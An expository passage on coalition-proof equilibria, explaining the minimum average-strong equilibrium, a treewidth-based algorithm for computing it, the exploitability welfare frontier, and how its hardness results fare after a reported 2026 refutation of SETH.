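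1. Start from an outcome with the largest $W$, and suppose a coalition $S$ deviates so that each member's payoff rises from $u_i$ to more than $2u_i$. Call the new payoff $u_i'$.
2. Each successful link inside the coalition contributes to two members' payoffs, so after the deviation there are at most $\tfrac12 \sum_{i \in S} u_i'$ such links. $\Delta W_S$ cannot exceed this number.
3. Therefore $\Delta W \ge \sum_{i \in S} (u_i' - u_i) - \tfrac12 \sum_{i \in S} u_i' = \sum_{i \in S} (\tfrac12 u_i' - u_i) > 0$, which is impossible because $W$ was already at its maximum.

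The argument covers coalitions of every size. In the ten-player game without a 3-strong equilibrium, the three players who deviate multiply their payoffs by 1.5, 2 and 2, so a tolerance of 1.5 is enough to exclude this deviation. Feldman and Tamir proved the same kind of guarantee for costs, with a limit of 5/4, in scheduling on three identical machines.

Rahn and Schäfer also proved that deciding whether an exact strong equilibrium exists in these games is NP-complete, even for coalitions of constant size.

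In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an approximate equilibrium for $\alpha = 5/3$, since a player who defects alone raises their payoff from 0.6 to 1. Mutual defection requires $\alpha = 3$. If only one player defects, no finite $\alpha$ is large enough, because the other player gets 0 and any gain from 0 is infinite as a ratio.

### The minimum average-strong equilibrium

Liu and colleagues measure gains by their size instead of as a factor, and they don't fix the tolerance in advance. Their minimum average-strong equilibrium, or MASE, minimises the largest average gain of any coalition. It is a lottery $\pi$ over outcomes that solves

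$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{S}\ \max_{b_S}\ \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[u_i(b_S, a_{-S}) - u_i(a)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over the coalitions that may deviate and $b_S$ over their joint deviations. In a finite game the largest average gain changes continuously with the lottery, and the set of lotteries is compact, so a minimum always exists.

The average suits coalitions whose members can pay one another, because they care about their total gain, and dividing by the number of members makes coalitions of different sizes comparable. If the coalition of all players may deviate, the minimum cannot be negative, since that coalition can always choose the outcome with the highest total payoff. The minimum is zero exactly when some lottery is sum-strong. Even if members cannot pay one another, a positive minimum means that every coalition has at least one member who gains no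 more than that amount.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, the largest average gain to a coalition is 0.4 at both mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Tossing a coin to decide which player defects reduces it to 0.1. Each player then expects 0.5, and would expect 0.6 if she alone switched to always defecting or if both always cooperated.

No lottery can lower this figure. Let $c$ be the probability of mutual cooperation, $d$ that of mutual defection, $x$ that of only player 2 defecting and $y$ that of only player 1 defecting. Three possible gains are:

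- Player 1 gains $g_1 = 0.4c + 0.2x$ by always defecting.
- Player 2 gains $g_2 = 0.4c + 0.2y$ by always defecting.
- The pair gains an average of $g_{12} = 0.1(x + y) + 0.4d$ by always cooperating.

A weighted average of the three is

$$\tfrac14 g_1 + \tfrac14 g_2 + \tfrac12 g_{12} = 0.2c + 0.1(x+y) + 0.2d \ge 0.1,$$

because the four probabilities add up to 1. The largest of the three gains is at least as big as their weighted average, so it is at least 0.1. It equals 0.1 only if $c = d = 0$ and neither $x$ nor $y$ exceeds ½, which leaves the fair coin as the only solution. If the players can only randomise independently, the best they can do is cooperate with probability ½ each, which leaves gains of 0.15.

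The solution is still unstable, since each player alone, and the two together, could gain 0.1. The calculation assumes that players decide whether to deviate before they know the result of the coin toss. A player who learns that it is her turn to cooperate can expect 0 if she does, but can get 0.2 by defecting. The coin toss therefore works only if players commit in advance or don't bother to deviate for a small gain.

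### Finding the minimum in large games

For a small game, a linear program computes the exact minimum. Its variables are the probability of each outcome and a bound $w$, and it minimises $w$ subject to $w$ being at least every coalition's average gain from every deviation. With 100 players and two actions each, however, the program would have $2^{100}$ probability variables.

Liu and colleagues instead set up a repeated game between a "correlator", who picks outcomes, and a "deviator", who picks a coalition and a joint deviation. The deviator's payoff is the coalition's average gain, and the correlator loses the same amount.

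1. In each round, the correlator picks the outcome that would have cost least against all the deviator's earlier choices, after adding some random noise.
2. The deviator picks the coalition and deviation that would have gained most against the correlator's earlier outcomes, again with noise. The noise keeps both from jumping back and forth.
3. After $T$ rounds, the lottery that draws one of the correlator's past outcomes at random is close to a MASE. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

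The difficulty is finding the best outcome in each round without listing every outcome. The algorithm uses a graph in which two players are linked if both their actions affect the same player's payoff. A tree decomposition covers this graph with overlapping groups of players, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Every link must lie inside some bag, and the bags that contain a given player must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any decomposition. The treewidth is 1 for a tree with at least one link and $n-1$ for a complete graph.

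Suppose 100 players stand in a row. Each has two actions, and her payoff depends on her own action and those of her neighbours. Any three consecutive players are then all linked, so the bags are the 98 groups of three consecutive players and the treewidth is 2. Each bag has eight combinations of actions. The algorithm goes along the row and records the best result so far for each combination of actions of the two players that adjacent bags share. It considers 784 combinations instead of $2^{100}$ outcomes.

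Liu and colleagues also prove that some MASE has relatively few different outcomes. For this row, with coalitions of at most two, their bound is 40,001.

If even one player's payoff depends on what everybody does, all players are linked to each other and the treewidth is $n-1$, so the method saves nothing. In games whose payoffs are sums over pairs of players, such as coordination games, the relevant treewidth is instead that of the original graph.

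With at most $A$ actions per player and treewidth $\mathrm{tw}$, the running time is proportional to

$$T \cdot (\text{number of coalitions}) \cdot (\text{number of bags}) \cdot A^{\mathrm{tw}+1}.$$

The second factor, the number of coalitions, limits the method more than the emphasis on treewidth suggests. A game with 100 players has 5,050 coalitions of at most two players, but about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ coalitions of any size. The algorithm is therefore practical for large games only if few coalitions can deviate, for example because coalitions are limited to two players.

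Liu and colleagues compared it with standard learning algorithms, in which each player adjusts to maximise her own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, those algorithms reach mutual defection, with a total payoff of 0.4, while the MASE gives 1. In the Stag Hunt, which has a better and a worse Nash equilibrium, they reach the worse one, and the MASE is the better one. In random games with payoffs summed over pairs of players, the learning algorithms leave coalitions of at most two more to gain as the game gets larger. But in random games with full payoff tables, the best lottery that no individual wants to leave comes close to the MASE. Much of the algorithms' weakness against coalitions in these games seems to come from which equilibrium they select, and it can be reduced without giving up protection against individuals.

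### The exploitability welfare frontier

The coin toss in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises total payoff from 0.4 to 1 but lets each player gain 0.1 by defecting. Liu and colleagues define the exploitability of a lottery as the most that any player can gain by deviating alone. Their exploitability welfare frontier gives the highest total payoff of any lottery whose exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$.

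For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the frontier follows from the formulas above. Moving probability $t$ from mutual defection equally to the two outcomes with one defector raises the total payoff by $0.6t$ and each player's gain from defecting by $0.1t$. Once mutual defection has no probability left, the only way to raise the total further is to move probability to mutual cooperation. Moving $t$ adds $0.2t$ to the total and $0.3t$ to each player's gain from defecting.

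| Tolerated gain ε | Highest total payoff | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | both defect |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | both defect half the time, one defects half the time |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | one defects |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | one defects half the time, both cooperate half the time |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | both cooperate |

The first 0.1 of tolerance buys 0.6 in total payoff and the next 0.3 buys only 0.2. The MASE is at the bend.

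The frontier has this shape in every game. It never falls, because a larger tolerance permits more lotteries, and it consists of straight segments, because each point solves a linear program. It is concave because a mixture of two lotteries has the average of their total payoffs and at most the average of their exploitabilities. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no lottery has exploitability above 1, so by concavity the frontier at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total. This bound is often weak. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it guarantees 10% of the best possible total, while the frontier for the Prisoner's Dilemma reaches 83%.

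To compute points on the frontier, Liu and colleagues reuse the MASE algorithm with only the individual players and the full coalition as possible deviators. The full coalition's average gain is the shortfall from the best total payoff, divided by the number of players. Weighting individuals' gains by $w$ and the full coalition's gain by $1-w$ therefore trades exploitability against total payoff, and a binary search finds the weight that meets a given tolerance. Because only $n+1$ coalitions are involved, the running time here depends mainly on treewidth. Without a limit on treewidth, computing even the point at $\varepsilon = 0$ is NP-hard in eight common families of games, including congestion and scheduling games.

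### Hardness results after October 2026

Liu and colleagues prove three hardness results about the MASE itself. One is that, although a lottery that no individual wants to leave is easy to find, it is NP-hard to minimise the largest gain from an individual deviation. This gain can be negative, in which case every deviation loses and the task is to make the smallest loss as large as possible. The proof starts from the problem of sharing goods so that the worst-off person expects as much as possible, and translates it into this task. Another result uses the smallest gain among a coalition's members, as in Aumann's condition, instead of their average gain. The minimum is then NP-hard to approximate even in games with few outcomes and a treewidth of 2. The minimum is negative in the games that both proofs construct, so neither proof shows that it is hard to tell whether an equilibrium exists.

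The factor $A^{\mathrm{tw}}$ in the running time is unavoidable. The proof starts from the problem of colouring a graph's nodes with $q$ colours so that no two neighbours match. Each node becomes a player who picks a colour and always gets 0. Each link becomes a player with no choice to make, who gets 1 if the link's two ends have different colours and 0 otherwise. Each permitted coalition consists of a link and its two ends. The largest average gain of any coalition is a third of the highest probability that a link's two ends match, so the minimum is zero exactly when a valid colouring exists. An algorithm that found the MASE in time $(A-\varepsilon)^{\mathrm{tw}}$, up to polynomial factors, would therefore colour graphs equally quickly.

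Daniel Lokshtanov, Dániel Marx and Saket Saurabh had shown that no colouring algorithm is that fast if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH is about formulas made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. It states that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a clause length for which no algorithm can decide in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ whether a formula with $n$ variables is satisfiable.

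SETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that handles any fixed clause length in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

up to polynomial factors. Lance Fortnow explained on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that this refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), under which clauses of length three already require time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, and SETH along with it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

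The table sorts the hardness results by the assumption they need.

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| no polynomial-time algorithm for the NP-hard and co-NP-hard problems above | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| no MASE algorithm in time $(A-\varepsilon)^{\mathrm{tw}}$ | SETH | lost this support |
| the same bound, for three or more actions | SETH for treewidth | open, and a valid replacement |
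| no MASE algorithm in time $2^{\mathrm{tw}^{1-\varepsilon}}$ | Satisfiability Hypothesis | open, with a weaker bound |

The NP-hardness proofs don't rely on SETH. They show that a polynomial-time algorithm for these problems would give one for every problem in NP, and the new algorithm is still far from polynomial. Fortnow notes that it doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into formulas can add too many variables. The colouring game also shows, without SETH, that it is NP-hard to decide whether the minimum average gain is zero, because colouring with three colours is NP-complete.

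The bound on treewidth can no longer rest on its original premise, but as Fortnow also points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues, 2026) lists weaker hypotheses that have not been refuted. One of them, CNF-SETH, concerns formulas with no limit on clause length. It implies that no algorithm decides satisfiability in time $(2-\varepsilon)^{\mathrm{tw}}$, up to polynomial factors, where $\mathrm{tw}$ is the treewidth of the graph that links variables appearing in the same clause. This is enough to show that colouring with $q \ge 3$ colours still requires time $q^{\mathrm{tw}}$, so Liu and colleagues' proof works unchanged. Their footnote describes SETH without a limit on clause length, so the assumption they stated is CNF-SETH, which remains open.

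The treewidth hypothesis can survive because it concerns very large formulas with small treewidth, where an algorithm that takes time $2^{o(n)}$ does not help. There is also some evidence for a close relative of the hypothesis that uses pathwidth, which is the same measure as treewidth but with the bags arranged in a line. Lampis (2024), in *The Primal Pathwidth SETH*, proves that refuting the pathwidth version is equivalent to speeding up the standard algorithm for colouring, or for any of several other problems, such as choosing the fewest nodes that neighbour all the rest. Treewidth is never larger than pathwidth, so a faster MASE algorithm would improve all of these algorithms. Many researchers have tried and failed to improve them, but the same was true of satisfiability algorithms before October 2026.

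A more cautious assumption gives a slightly weaker bound. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ cannot be solved in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis. The paper shows that the hypothesis rules out colouring an $n$-node graph with three colours in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$. Since treewidth is below $n$, it also rules out a MASE algorithm running in time $2^{\mathrm{tw}^{1-\varepsilon}}$ up to polynomial factors. Under this hypothesis, the dependence on treewidth must still be almost exponential, but the base $A$ is no longer certain.

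For approximate solutions, Liu and colleagues also assume that every polynomial-time randomised algorithm has a polynomial-time deterministic counterpart. This isn't quite enough, because the counterpart could be polynomially slower, turning a running time of $3^{\mathrm{tw}}$ into $9^{\mathrm{tw}}$. The assumption is unnecessary if the algorithm lists the outcomes in its lottery. At the accuracy they require, at least one listed outcome is a conflict-free colouring whenever one exists, so checking the list finds it.

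None of this changes what anyone can compute today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.
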